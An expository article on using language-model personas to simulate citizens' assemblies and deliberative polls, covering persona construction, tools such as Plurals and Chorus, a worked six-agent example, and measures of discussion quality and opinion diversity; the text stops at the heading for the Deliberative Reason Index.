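# Simulating public deliberation with language-model personas

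## Public deliberation and the proposals to simulate it

Simulated public deliberation uses large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play a group of citizens discussing a policy question. A researcher writes a description of each citizen, known as a persona, and has a model speak for each one in turn. Proponents hope that officials and scholars can learn something about how real people would discuss the question from the transcript, or from the opinions the simulated citizens report at the end. Most of the proposals date from 2024 and 2025. They take their idea of good discussion from an older practice, the minipublic.

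### Minipublics

Deliberation here means discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared problem before they decide or advise. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that this exchange, and not only a count of votes, makes laws legitimate. Parliaments do some of this, but mixed with a good deal of party strategy. A minipublic attempts a purer form. Organisers bring together ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations.

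The citizens' assembly is a rare and the most elaborate kind of minipublic. In *Key trends*, a chapter of a 2020 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Česnulaitytė found only six among 282 minipublics in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries. On average, the assemblies had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks.

Organisers fill the seats by stratified random selection. They draw names at random but decide in advance how many members they need from each sex, age band, education level and so on (and sometimes from each side of the issue), so that the group resembles the population. The members first read prepared material and question experts, activists and people with a stake in the issue. Then they talk in groups, with a facilitator who keeps the discussion civil and encourages quiet members to speak. They decide on recommendations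 by consensus or by vote, and the organisers pass these on to the relevant legislature or agency, which usually doesn't have to follow them.

A deliberative poll ends in a survey instead of a joint recommendation. Participants answer the same questions before and after they receive information and discuss it, and the result is the change in their answers. A Stanford University centre organised a large deliberative poll, America in One Room, at a resort in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, drew a stratified sample of registered American voters and randomly split it into a group to invite and a control group that would only be surveyed. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online archive of participation projects, 2,741 people in the first group completed the opening questionnaire and 526 became delegates.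 Over two days, the delegates discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment in small moderated groups, using a briefing booklet vetted by experts from both parties. They also questioned panels of experts and presidential candidates.

The delegates' opinions changed considerably. Before the event, 37% favoured cutting the number of refugees the country resettles and 40% opposed it; afterwards, 61% opposed it. Support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell, most of all among Democrats. Participedia reports that the gap between the parties narrowed significantly on 22 of 47 proposals. The control group lived through the same weeks of news without attending, so the organisers could separate the effect of the event from other influences. Recruitment was a weaker part of the design, because the delegates were all willing to travel to Dallas for a weekend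 of policy discussion, and such people may not change their minds the way others would.

The organisers nonetheless treat the second survey as an estimate of what the whole electorate would think if it could study the issues under good conditions. A deliberative poll is therefore already a substitute for a discussion that the wider public never has, and a simulation of the poll would be one step further removed from that discussion.

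Minipublics are expensive and slow to run. Česnulaitytė put the average cost of a citizens' assembly at about €1.82 million and that of a citizens' jury, a smaller format with some 34 members and about four days of meetings, at about €67,000. There were no figures for deliberative polls. Chwalisz reported for the OECD that nearly half of the processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and that the meetings then took 3.7 days on average, spread over 6.6 weeks. Governments use minipublics more than they once did. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with a peak of 62 in 2021. But these processes involved only a little more than 80,000 randomly selected people in total.

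### Language models and personas

An LLM is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. They then train it further to follow instructions and avoid giving offence. The model writes an answer by generating one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Because every prediction depends on all the text before it, whoever writes the beginning can steer what follows. A persona prompt does this by describing a person, such as a retired bus driver of 63 who rents a flat in Busan, and instructing the model to answer as that person would. The model then produces the sort of answer that its training makes likely after such a description. Its training text includes what bus drivers have written, and also a great deal that other people have written about them.

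The prompt can change a model's answers drastically. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put questions from Korean national surveys to OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. On a question about climate technology, the model chose the first of two positions 100% of the time without a persona, 76% with personas that gave only sex, age, education and region, and 12% when a life story was added. Among Koreans who had answered the real survey, 51% chose that position. On this question, the most detailed personas were therefore nearly as far from public opinion as no persona at all, but in the opposite direction.

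An agent is a model that takes turns in a discussion under one persona. A simulated deliberation puts several agents in one conversation, sometimes with people among them. In AI mediation, by contrast, the participants are all people, and the model helps them, for instance by drafting a statement they might all accept.

### What the proposals would use simulation for

Two scholars of deliberation propose the widest range of uses for simulation. They tried out simulated discussions on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, using a series of prompts that anyone can paste into ChatGPT. They want simulation to complement minipublics, much as minipublics are supposed to complement elections and wider public debate.

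The most obvious use is rehearsal, in which an authority that plans to consult citizens would first run the discussion with agents. Jang and colleagues, whose own results make them doubtful, explain the appeal well. Policymakers could see which arguments come up, which groups might side with each other, where disagreement persists and how views shift once people have heard competing reasons. A rehearsal might also expose a badly framed question in time to change it. The two scholars go further and suggest that local governments, universities or businesses short of money could run a simulation in place of an advisory minipublic. This is hard to reconcile with their own view that AI should not replace talking to the people a decision affects.

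Their most carefully worked-out proposal is for training facilitators. Nearly all minipublics rely on facilitators, and finding enough good ones for a dozen parallel groups is hard. Manuals help only so far, because people learn the job by doing it. The two scholars imagine a simulated discussion that appears as text on a screen. The trainee can type an intervention at any moment and see whether the agents take it up, misunderstand it or ignore it. Afterwards the agents fill in a survey on how fair the session was and quote the moments they liked or disliked. Several trainees can start from an identical group, which is impossible with human participants, and a trainee who handled a quarrel badly can try again. An experienced facilitator would then talk through what a human group might have done differently. That last step seems essential, since a trainee who practises only on polite and articulate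 agents could be unprepared for real participants.

Simulated deliberation could also inform decisions in an emergency. Oregon convened a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July and August 2020, which was fast by the standards of the field, but the controversies it was meant to advise on were already intense. The two scholars sketch an alternative for a health official in New Zealand. Before an emergency, the official runs pilot simulations until the personas reflect the country's regions, communities and long-standing grievances reasonably well. When a new virus appears, the official adds the specifics to the prompt and within minutes has a draft deliberation on quarantine, travel, contact tracing and vaccination. After an hour of editing, a five-page summary goes to the communities concerned, which respond within 72 hours. People still have a say, but they respond to an agenda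 that the model wrote, so a concern missing from the draft may be harder to raise than in an open consultation.

Simulation might also supply perspectives missing from a real discussion. Organisers who cannot afford to recruit a varied group could add an agent or two and have the facilitator press the human members to answer the points the agents raise. The two scholars would allow this only where little is at stake, and never as a substitute for trying to recruit people from marginalised communities. Their example of a suitable setting is a class whose students all come from similar backgrounds.

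Classroom teaching is a separate use for these simulations. According to the two scholars, students benefit from structured discussion of public issues, but overworked teachers often lack the time and knowledge of the process needed to prepare a session. An interactive simulation would do much of the preparation for them.

### Cheap experiments on institutional design

The remaining use has attracted the most ambitious claims. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assembly works better with several rounds of discussion than with one. Each assembly yields a single observation, because the researcher is comparing whole events. Ten assemblies of each type would cost over €36 million at the OECD average. Twenty citizens' juries would cost about €1.3 million, which is still a large sum for an academic study that would answer just one question about design.

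*A Replica for our Democracies?* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025) sorts designers' choices by stage. Before the discussion, designers set rules for who takes part, who sets the agenda and what information people get. For the discussion itself, they set the format, the speaking turns, the facilitator's role and the way the group decides. Afterwards come reporting and follow-up. Testing variants on real communities is difficult for reasons besides money. A real assembly depends on local politics and on someone's willingness to fund it, so nobody can repeat it exactly, and organisers can hardly stop halfway, change a rule and start again. Laboratory groups are easier to control, but their members know researchers are watching and may behave differently as a result.

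They propose a digital twin, a computer model that is continually updated with data from the real thing it represents. Engineers first built such models for spacecraft and factories. *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, a condensed version of their argument, works through the case of a city minipublic on environmental funding. The agents receive ages, incomes and education levels in the city's proportions. Data from online participation platforms supply estimates of who speaks up, who only reads and who drops out. A designer can then vary one rule at a time, for example by replacing a plain lottery with a stratified one, and see whether the group stays diverse after many of those invited decline. To check the twin, the designer would use it to re-run a past process and compare the simulated outcome with the real one.

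LLMs are only one component of this plan. Much of it relies on older techniques such as agent-based modelling, in which programmers write the rules of behaviour themselves. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that if the rule for dropping out is too simple, the finding about diversity will be wrong. They would study the aftermath of a deliberation through records of real cases rather than simulate it, because it depends too much on context. They also write that they do not mean to replace real deliberative communities.

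Špecián (2024) makes a bolder case in *Digital Homunculi*. He argues that democracies have plenty of ideas for new institutions but almost no way to test them, a problem he calls the experimentation bottleneck. Trials are expensive and take years, and research ethics rightly rules out some of the most informative ones, such as pushing a political system until it fails. He expects digital homunculi, his term for LLM agents that imitate individual humans, to ease all these constraints. He cites one system that ran its agents for about half a dollar per simulated hour. Researchers could test many designs with agents and run human trials only on the few that looked promising. He also thinks agents might one day provide better evidence than experiments on people do.

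Špecián acknowledges several faults in the method. Developers train their models to be agreeable, so homunculi may be more generous and less prejudiced than voters. Companies change their models without warning, sometimes in the middle of a study. Models also do worst on situations that their training text hardly covers, which is a serious problem when the purpose is to explore untried institutions. Špecián proposes to judge a simulation by whether its predictions come true, regardless of how it works internally. That test is fair where there are outcomes to predict, but an untried institution has none, and a good record on familiar cases is only indirect evidence. The human trial at the end of his sequence must therefore still provide most of the evidence.

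Other proposals would extend the method further. Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, suggests simulating citizens' assemblies that can make binding decisions, a power most real ones lack. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) proposes calibrating a digital twin on small-group discussion and then running it with millions of virtual users. Nobody has data on a deliberation of that size, so researchers would have to assume that findings from small groups also apply to a whole country.

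### Three aims that need different evidence

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what somebody wants from it, and the proposals tend to run three aims together.

One purpose of simulation is to predict what a public would conclude. For this, the agents have to start with the opinions people really hold, in the right proportions, and then change their minds about as often as people do and for similar reasons. Surveys can test the starting opinions, but testing how they change requires records of real deliberations. Experiments on institutional design also depend on prediction, though they may tolerate some errors. A simulation that overstates support for a policy could still show correctly which of two recruitment rules produces the more varied group, as long as its errors are the same under both rules. That may sometimes be true, but researchers would have to demonstrate it. The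 aim of prediction can also conflict with the wish for exemplary discussions. The two scholars suggest prompts that steer agents towards the ideals of deliberative theory, such as weighing the drawbacks of every option. Agents that follow such prompts may hold a better discussion than citizens would, and therefore be a worse guide to what citizens would say.

Surfacing arguments is a more modest aim. It doesn't matter whether 30% or 60% of the agents hold a view, as long as the view comes up and some agent gives decent reasons for it. The main risk is omission, especially of a concern that only a small group has, and the natural check is to compare the agents' list with the arguments real participants made. Jang and colleagues suggest this as the more promising role, after finding that their agents represented Korean opinion poorly. The emergency consultation also fits this aim, as long as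 the official treats the draft as a list of points for people to answer. An official who reads it as a sign of what the public will tolerate is using it as a prediction, and needs the evidence that prediction requires.

Training and teaching fall somewhat outside this scheme. A simulated group used for practice need not match any population, but it must react to a clumsy question roughly as people would. It should be judged by whether trainees do better afterwards with a real group.

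Speaking for an absent person is the most demanding aim. A model could get the average opinion of every age group right and still misstate what a particular tenant thinks about a rent cap, so its accuracy has to be checked for each person. This problem arises when an agent votes or negotiates for a named citizen, but not when an invented persona joins a classroom discussion, since that persona represents nobody in particular. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes earlier proposals for digital twins that would act as assistants, mediators or delegates for individual citizens. The paper models political parties instead, because of concerns about privacy, manipulation and citizens losing the habit of doing politics for themselves.

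## How a simulated deliberation is built

A simulated deliberation starts with the personas. The builder then places the agents in a discussion, briefs them, decides when each one speaks and how much of the discussion it sees, and chooses how to record opinions and reach a conclusion. Researchers handle these steps quite differently, and several of the choices can change the outcome.

### Personas

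The simplest persona is one line of demographic attributes, such as the sex, age, education and region used by Jang and colleagues in their most basic version. A builder can produce thousands of these in proportions that match the census. But two people who share all four attributes get the same prompt, and the model has to fill in everything else about them.

A life story gives the model more information about the persona. Researchers often have models write these stories because few have thousands of real biographies. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced this method, along with a public collection of about 10,000 stories. In *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform that builds on the method, a model answers interview questions as an imaginary person. The questions come from the American Voices Project, an interview study at Stanford. *Identity,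 Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) explains how to keep such a person consistent. The model receives each question together with all the earlier questions and answers, so that someone who grew up on a farm in the second answer doesn't grow up in a city in the fifth. A second model discards weak answers.

The model is not told what sort of person to invent, so the demographics are determined after the story is written. *Anamnesis* puts the story in a model's prompt, asks it multiple-choice questions about details such as age and education, then selects stories to match the target population. The stories usually come from a base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions. According to *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), base models keep a wider range of tone, moral judgment and political leaning. *Virtual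 Personas* reports a match with human survey answers up to 18% closer than with other methods, on one measure of distance. Still, a generated biography contains no new information about the public. The model invents the details, and the Korean climate question showed how far such details can push an answer in the wrong direction.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, started from the opinions of members of real citizens' assemblies and left out demographics. Before deliberating, the members had rated a list of statements about their topic. Flechtner standardised the ratings for each statement (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation) and sorted the members into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm places five centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its people, and repeats the last two steps until nobody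 changes cluster. For each cluster, Flechtner kept the five statements on which its average rating differed most from the whole assembly's. In a consultation about an old timber bridge in Fremantle, Australia, one cluster of eight people agreed far more than the rest that replacing the bridge would diminish the town, and far less that the town shouldn't be tied to its past.

A model then wrote the five positions as a short statement of values, with no name, age or occupation. A second model read only this text and tried to pick out the original five statements from the full list. If it didn't identify at least three of them with the right direction of opinion, the first model tried again. Each persona took about six attempts on average. The check shows that the text conveys the cluster's views, but not that anyone in the cluster would argue for them that way.

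Flechtner gave each five-agent group one persona from every cluster. The clusters on Swiss health insurance had 21, 12, 11, 11 and 1 members, so the one-member cluster got as many turns as the cluster of 21. This suits a simulation meant to bring out arguments, but it distorts predictions of what the assembly would conclude.

Builders can also start from records of real individuals. Jang and colleagues made 498 agents from the first survey of a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They sampled the records so that the respondents' opinions matched those of the panel, but left each respondent's opinion out of the persona, so the agent had to form a view from age, sex, province, occupation and party.

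Richer records don't always help. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a model infer personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. Personas based on data from outside the target survey rarely did better than naming one demographic attribute, largely because the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly and put them in the wrong group. Answers to other questions in the same survey worked better, especially when more of them were used. Some researchers use more material about each person, putting a whole interview in the prompt or fine-tuning a model on one person's words so that it can represent them.

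### One model or separate agents

The quickest way to make personas talk is to have one model write the whole conversation. The two scholars of deliberation do this with 17 messages. In the first, the user asks for ten personas with different relationships to the issue. The user then asks whether any important perspective is missing and has the model revise the list. The next messages cover the purpose (five policy options, each with pros, cons and trade-offs), a division into two groups, and background information, which the model should only acknowledge.

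The model now writes a discussion in each group about the values at stake and merges the two resulting lists of values. It reshuffles the groups and writes a brainstorming session in each that produces ten options, then reshuffles them again and has both groups weigh every option. Finally, it ranks the options on behalf of each persona.

This follows the agenda of a well-run minipublic and requires no programming. But a single model writes every line and can see all ten personas, so no speaker's views are hidden from it when it writes the others. It can give one persona an objection because the next has a good reply. The first group's discussion is also still in the chat when the model writes the second group's, so agreement between the groups means little. In the published excerpt, about mental health in schools, nearly every speaker raises a new concern and the facilitator neatly restates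 it. The two scholars concede that people don't talk like this and compare the result to dialogue in a novel.

Researchers who want to measure something tend to run each persona as a separate agent. For every turn, a program sends the model a new request, known as a call, containing one persona, the question and the discussion so far. The program adds the reply to a shared log and moves on to the next speaker. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's only memory is the text in its prompt. This lets the researcher keep an answer private, hide a particular turn or replace one persona without changing the others. The agents are still not independent in the way that strangers are, because they usually all run on the same model and share its knowledge and habits of argument.

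### Seats, briefing and rules

Researchers often deliberately give a room of agents a different mix of opinions from the population's. Jang and colleagues used a survey of 640 personas to seat six agents, three on each side of the question. On one question, 97% of the personas put adapting to floods and heat waves ahead of expanding renewable energy, so the three agents for the other side had to come from about 19 personas. On a question about parental leave and flexible work, fewer than three personas dissented, so the researchers could not fill a balanced room. Balanced rooms are useful for seeing whether arguments change minds, but they do not represent the population.

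Another approach is to change one panel member and keep the others the same. In *A deliberation experiment*, a guide to a package for the R programming language, panels of three discuss a four-day working week. The third member is either a finance director obsessed with costs or an even-tempered human-resources generalist, and each version of the panel runs five times. The guide describes simulated agents as "models of discourse, not of people".

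Researchers put briefing material directly into the prompt. For the reactor question, Jang and colleagues wrote two summaries, one for each side, of about 340 Korean characters apiece, and randomized their order. The agents received far less information than the human panel, which had presentations and study materials, followed by a three-day session with experts and moderators.

Speaking order matters because later speakers can respond to more of the other agents. Both Jang et al. and Flechtner randomized the order in each round and let every agent read the full transcript.

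Opinions are harder to record than speech. Jang and colleagues asked each agent privately to choose between two positions and kept the answer out of the log, so no agent, including the one that gave it, could react to it later. Flechtner's second survey showed agents the transcript and their own earlier answers and asked them to update those answers in light of the deliberation. Asking for an update suggests that some change is expected, while showing the old answers may keep the new ones close to them. The two methods could therefore find different amounts of change after the same discussion.

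Many simulations stop there and report the answers, as a deliberative poll does. Others also have the agents make a decision. In the four-day-week example, each agent votes privately and gives a one-sentence reason, and the package returns the votes and the panel's decision. A separate agent can also read the discussion and write a report.

### Plurals

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python library that turns most of these choices into parts a programmer can combine: agents, structures and moderators.

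An agent in Plurals has a model, a task and a profile. The programmer can write the profile or have Plurals base it on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of American citizens. Plurals picks the respondent using the survey's weights, so that the draws resemble the population, and turns that person's demographics and political views into a description. Agents can also have combination instructions, which tell them how to use what other agents have written. One version tells agents to favour rational arguments, and another tells them to value testimony and storytelling. Plurals adds these instructions to the prompt only if there are earlier responses to combine.

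The structure determines which responses each agent sees. In an ensemble, each agent works alone. A chain passes responses from one agent to the next, and the programmer can repeat it, shuffle the order each time and limit how many earlier responses an agent sees. In a debate, two agents take turns. In a graph, the programmer draws arrows to show which agents receive which responses. In one example, a woman from the survey comments on an email about a workplace incident, and a human-resources manager, a public-relations representative and a new employee see her comments before writing their own. This gives her more influence than the others. The arrows can't form a loop, so she can't see their responses to her comments.

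A moderator takes no part in the discussion and summarises it at the end. It can even write its own instructions from the task.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system with human judges. Twenty crowdworkers looked at pairs of debate responses about ballot measures and tried to tell which came from agents under the rational instruction and which from agents under the emotional one. They were right 89% of the time. Three more experiments compared a model's unaided proposals with ones that drew on a simulated focus group. Each had 20 judges from the intended audience:

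| Proposal | Judges | How often they chose the focus-group version |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel company | Conservatives | 88% |
| Charter school | Liberal parents | 69% |
| Homeless shelter in the judge's neighbourhood | Liberals | 66% |

These results show whether a text appeals to its audience, which is useful to a campaigner but is weak evidence about deliberation. The ten simulated conservatives in the solar test never saw one another's answers. In the other two tests, simulated liberals criticised a draft and another agent revised it, but the competing text had no such revision. Some of the preference may be due to the revision alone, and a comparison with critics who had no persona would have helped to test that.

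### Chorus

In Plurals, the structure determines when each agent responds. In *CHORUS*, Koursaris, Domalis and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate online forums, where people come and go as they please. Their system produces artificial forum discussions, mainly so that developers can test software for analysing real ones. In a pilot, ten agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed extreme weather on a consultation platform for 20 minutes, which cost less than €2.

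Each persona includes a biography, beliefs, a writing style and participation habits. The pilot had four casual users, three advocates, two skeptics and one expert. The casual users wrote 10 to 20 words at a time from personal experience, while the expert wrote up to 100 words and could search the web. Every agent had a record of its own posts and votes and could read what others had posted. The expert and the skeptics got the full history, while the other agents got only the recent part.

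Koursaris and colleagues did not let the model decide when to post, since its own tendencies would then have set the pace. They used a Poisson process, the standard mathematical description of events that happen at random moments but at a steady average rate. If an agent posts λ times a minute on average, the probability of exactly k posts in t minutes is

P(k) = (λt)^k · e^(−λt) / k!

An agent that posts at a rate of λ posts a minute is expected to post λt times in t minutes, with an average gap of 1/λ minutes between posts. The expert's rate was 0.4, so it was expected to post eight times in the 20 minutes, or once every two and a half minutes on average. The chance that it stays silent for a given five minutes is e^(−2), about 14%. The busiest agents had a rate of 1.2 and were expected to post 24 times. The ten agents' rates add up to 7.8 posts a minute, and the pilot produced between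 3 and 13 posts a minute.

When an agent's turn comes, the program draws a random number to decide whether the agent replies or posts a new comment. Voting follows a separate schedule. The agent picks posts to vote on, and for each one the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and casts the vote only if the number exceeds the agent's threshold. The expert's threshold was 0.65, so about 35% of its intended votes went through.

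Anyone who wants to reuse Chorus should check the code. The published pseudocode draws waiting times from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so agents with higher rates would wait longer and post less. The pilot's activity instead fits the description in the text, since the expert posted least. The expert's replies don't fit the settings, however. It had a 60% chance of replying each time, yet all eight of its posts were new comments, which would happen less than once in a thousand runs.

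Another, more basic limitation of the timing model is that the agents' clocks are independent, so an outrageous comment doesn't prompt a rush of replies as it would on a real forum.

Thirty experts rated the discussion at 4.6 out of 5 for realism, 4.1 for coherence and 4.3 for usefulness to the analysis software. All of them were involved in the platform's project and were told in the questionnaire that the content was synthetic. Koursaris and colleagues did not compare the discussion with human posts or with a discussion written by a single model, so it is unclear what the personas and clocks contributed.

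### A six-agent room, step by step

In one room of Jang and colleagues' design, six agents discuss whether environmental policy should rely first on stronger penalties and law enforcement (position A) or on voluntary efforts by citizens and firms (position B), with three agents on each side. Each agent answers the private survey before the discussion starts, which takes six model calls in total.

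In round one, the program draws a speaking order. The first agent's prompt contains its persona, the issue, both positions, a note that no one has spoken yet, and an instruction to give its view in two to four sentences. The second agent gets the same kind of prompt with the first agent's statement added, and so on until all six have spoken. The program then surveys each agent again, this time with the six statements in the prompt. Rounds two and three repeat this with new speaking orders, and the statements from earlier rounds stay in the prompts. The last speaker's prompt in round three contains 17 earlier statements, and the final survey prompt contains all 18.

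Six agents speaking in three rounds take 18 model calls. Surveying all six agents four times takes another 24, for a total of 42 per room, not counting surveys of personas who weren't selected to take part. Running twenty such rooms on one question would take 840 calls.

The program stores two tables. The transcript has 18 rows, each with the round, the speaker and the text. The stance table has 24 entries, one for every agent at every survey. A careful researcher also keeps the personas, the exact prompts, the speaking orders and the name of the model. With invented answers, the stance table might look like this:

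| Agent | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | A | A |
| Total for A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Support for penalties falls only from three agents to two, although three of the six agents (2, 3 and 6) have switched sides. The totals also don't show the two switches in round two, because they cancel out. The transcript records which arguments came up and who answered whom. Neither table shows why agent 3 switched. It may have found an argument persuasive, or it may have answered differently just because the survey was repeated.

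### Settings that can change the result

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model assigns every possible next token a probability, and the software raises these probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at about 94% and 6%. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most likely token. Jang and colleagues used zero for surveys and one for speech, while Flechtner used zero throughout so that others could reproduce the runs. However, zero doesn't guarantee that runs can be reproduced. When Jang and colleagues repeated survey calls at zero, between 5% and 30% of the answers changed, depending on the model. A single simulated room is therefore a poor basis for any conclusion, even at a temperature of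 zero.

A single line in the prompt can also change how agents behave. In some runs, Jang and colleagues reminded each agent of its starting position before its first speech, and the agents changed sides far less often. Flechtner compared a bare instruction to deliberate with a longer one that asked agents to be respectful, aim for the common good and avoid premature consensus. Like the two scholars' prompts, the longer instruction may improve the discussion but make the simulation worse at prediction.

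The number of rounds limits who can respond to whom. In the first round, the first speaker has nobody to respond to, and every other agent can respond only to those who spoke earlier. A second round lets every agent respond to all the others. Flechtner used two rounds, and Jang and colleagues used three. Surveying the agents after every round at least shows whether their opinions are still shifting when the discussion ends.

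The model family can matter more than any of this. Jang and colleagues gave the same 640 personas to six models and asked whether housing support should loosen the income limits on loans or expand special provisions for newlyweds and families with children. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, 98% of the personas chose looser loan limits, compared with 16% with Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-flash. If a builder selects agents by their survey answers, the makeup of the group will therefore depend on the model. *A deliberation experiment* recommends running the same design with models from several providers to check that a finding isn't specific to one model.

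## What a faithful simulation must reproduce and how it is measured

The same personas can hold very different discussions depending on the model, the prompt and the seating, so researchers need a standard for judging the result. Jang and colleagues distinguish a normative standard from a descriptive one. The normative standard is an ideal discussion that is balanced and inclusive, with people responding to reasons. The descriptive standard is what real people do, and a simulation meets it if its agents behave enough like real people for findings about the agents to apply to people.

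The two standards can conflict when some participants stay silent. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 online deliberative poll with 38 American colleges and universities. On average, 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given agenda item. A simulation in which every agent speaks in every round comes closer to the ideal of equal participation but is less like a real group.

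To predict public deliberation, a simulation must reproduce how people actually deliberate, but researchers designed most measures of deliberation to judge how good a discussion is. When one of these measures is applied to a simulation, the simulation should score the same as people do, so a higher score is an error, as is a lower one.

### Two conditions

Jang and colleagues set two conditions for simulating how a particular population would deliberate. The first, opinion representation, requires the agents to reproduce how opinions are distributed across the population's demographic groups. Matching total support isn't enough. Suppose a town has equal numbers of tenants and homeowners, and 70% of tenants but only 30% of homeowners support a rent cap. If these shares were reversed among the agents, total support would still be 50%. But a designer who simulated a deliberation that few tenants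 agreed to join would find support above 50% when it should be below.

The second condition is interaction, which means that agents must respond to one another and the exchange must shape what they consider and conclude. A transcript alone can't establish this, because an agent can call another agent's point a good one and then give the answer it would have given anyway. A change of stance doesn't establish it either, since rereading its own arguments or repeating the survey may have changed the agent's answer.

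Jang and colleagues use two controls. In the re-ask, agents answer the survey again without any discussion. In the sealed monologue, each agent speaks for the same number of rounds but sees only its own earlier turns. In a hypothetical run, 10% of agents change sides in the re-ask, 30% in the monologue and 45% in the full discussion. Unstable answers could then account for the first 10 percentage points and the agents' own talk for the next 20. The remaining 15 seem to depend on the other speakers.

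A simulation can meet either condition without the other. Agents given the recorded answers of real respondents will hold the right opinions in the right groups, even if they are never affected by what the others write. Six agents that all start from a model's default position could be highly responsive to one another without representing any real group of people. Meeting both conditions is still not enough for prediction, because the agents might change sides far more often than people do.

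### Scoring the talk

Most evaluations include some score for the transcript. The best-known is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which political scientists published in 2003 and developed for parliamentary debates. Coders read each contribution and score qualities such as justification and respect. Jang and colleagues had language models do the coding with a short version of the index, to which they added reciprocity:

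| Quality | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives several reasons or a sophisticated one |
| Common good | 0: appeals to personal or group interest | 2: appeals explicitly to the good of society |
| Respect | 0: dismisses others | 2: shows explicit respect for others or their counterarguments |
| Reciprocity | 0: ignores others | 1: takes up a specific earlier point |

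These scores are less reliable than they look, especially for justification. Two of the researchers independently scored the same 105 turns. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.64 for respect but only 0.19 for justification. One gave an average of 1.36 out of 3 for justification and the other 2.39. Scores also depend on which model assigns them. GPT-6-sol scored the justification in its own debates at 2.75, while two models from other companies averaged 1.95. A modest gap in justification between agents and people could therefore be due to the scorer.

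AQuA is an automated version of the DQI. It uses adapters, which are small add-ons to a language model, trained on the judgments of human coders to rate twenty aspects of a contribution, including sarcasm and vulgarity. It then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 4. Flechtner reports an average of 2.98 for speech at Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A faithful simulation must reproduce this spread as well as the average, because the quality of real participants' speech varies. Agents' scores come close to the average but vary much less.

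Even for human discussions, a score is hard to interpret on its own. Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality. A more basic problem is that the scores describe how people talk, and an agent can be respectful and give excellent reasons without receiving anything the other participants said.

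Reciprocity comes closer to what the second condition requires, but a reply is an imperfect sign of listening. Scudder (2022), in *Listening Quality Index*, observes that someone may stay silent because an argument has convinced them, or because others are dominating the conversation. Scudder's index gives every listener a score for every speaker, so it includes silent participants. The listener must meet each criterion before moving to the next: reporting that they listened, not silencing the speaker, recalling what the speaker said, responding, responding with substance, and finally having the speaker report feeling heard. The index suits people better than agents, because an agent has the transcript in its prompt, which makes recall trivial, and its report of feeling heard is only generated text.

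Argument repertoire is a simpler measure. For each participant, a coder counts the distinct reasons given for each side. Someone who offers three reasons for stronger environmental penalties and one for voluntary efforts has a repertoire of three and one. This is relevant to simulations meant to bring out arguments because it shows whether the agents give reasons for more than one side. It doesn't show whether real citizens would have given those reasons, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this because their human data contain only opinions.

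### Measuring diversity

Discussion can bring different perspectives together only if the participants start with them. Organisers of minipublics try to ensure this through stratified selection. Flechtner argues that the diversity of agents' perspectives has to be measured, because models trained on much the same text start out with similar views.

Flechtner's measure is mean pairwise distance. Each participant's survey answers form a list of numbers, and the distance between two participants is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists. For n participants with answers x₁ to xₙ, the average over all pairs is

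D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

If three people answer two questions with (0, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4), the distances are 5, 4 and 3, and D is 4. If all three gave the same answers, D would be zero.

Across twelve citizens' assemblies with 407 respondents, D averaged 18.8 before deliberation and 17.6 afterwards, so the members moved slightly closer together. Flechtner standardised the answers, as for the personas, so these numbers depend on whose answers set the scale and have no meaning outside the study. A typical survey of this kind has at most about 50 items, so D could not have been much above 10 if the members' own answers had set the scale. The scale must come from something else, perhaps a pool that includes the agents' more uniform answers. Comparisons between people and agents on the same scale are still valid.

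D can be used to detect agents that are nearly identical, but a high D doesn't prove that they represent the population. Agents that answered at random would also have a high D, as would two hostile camps with nobody between them. The first condition also requires the agents to differ in the same ways as people in the population.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

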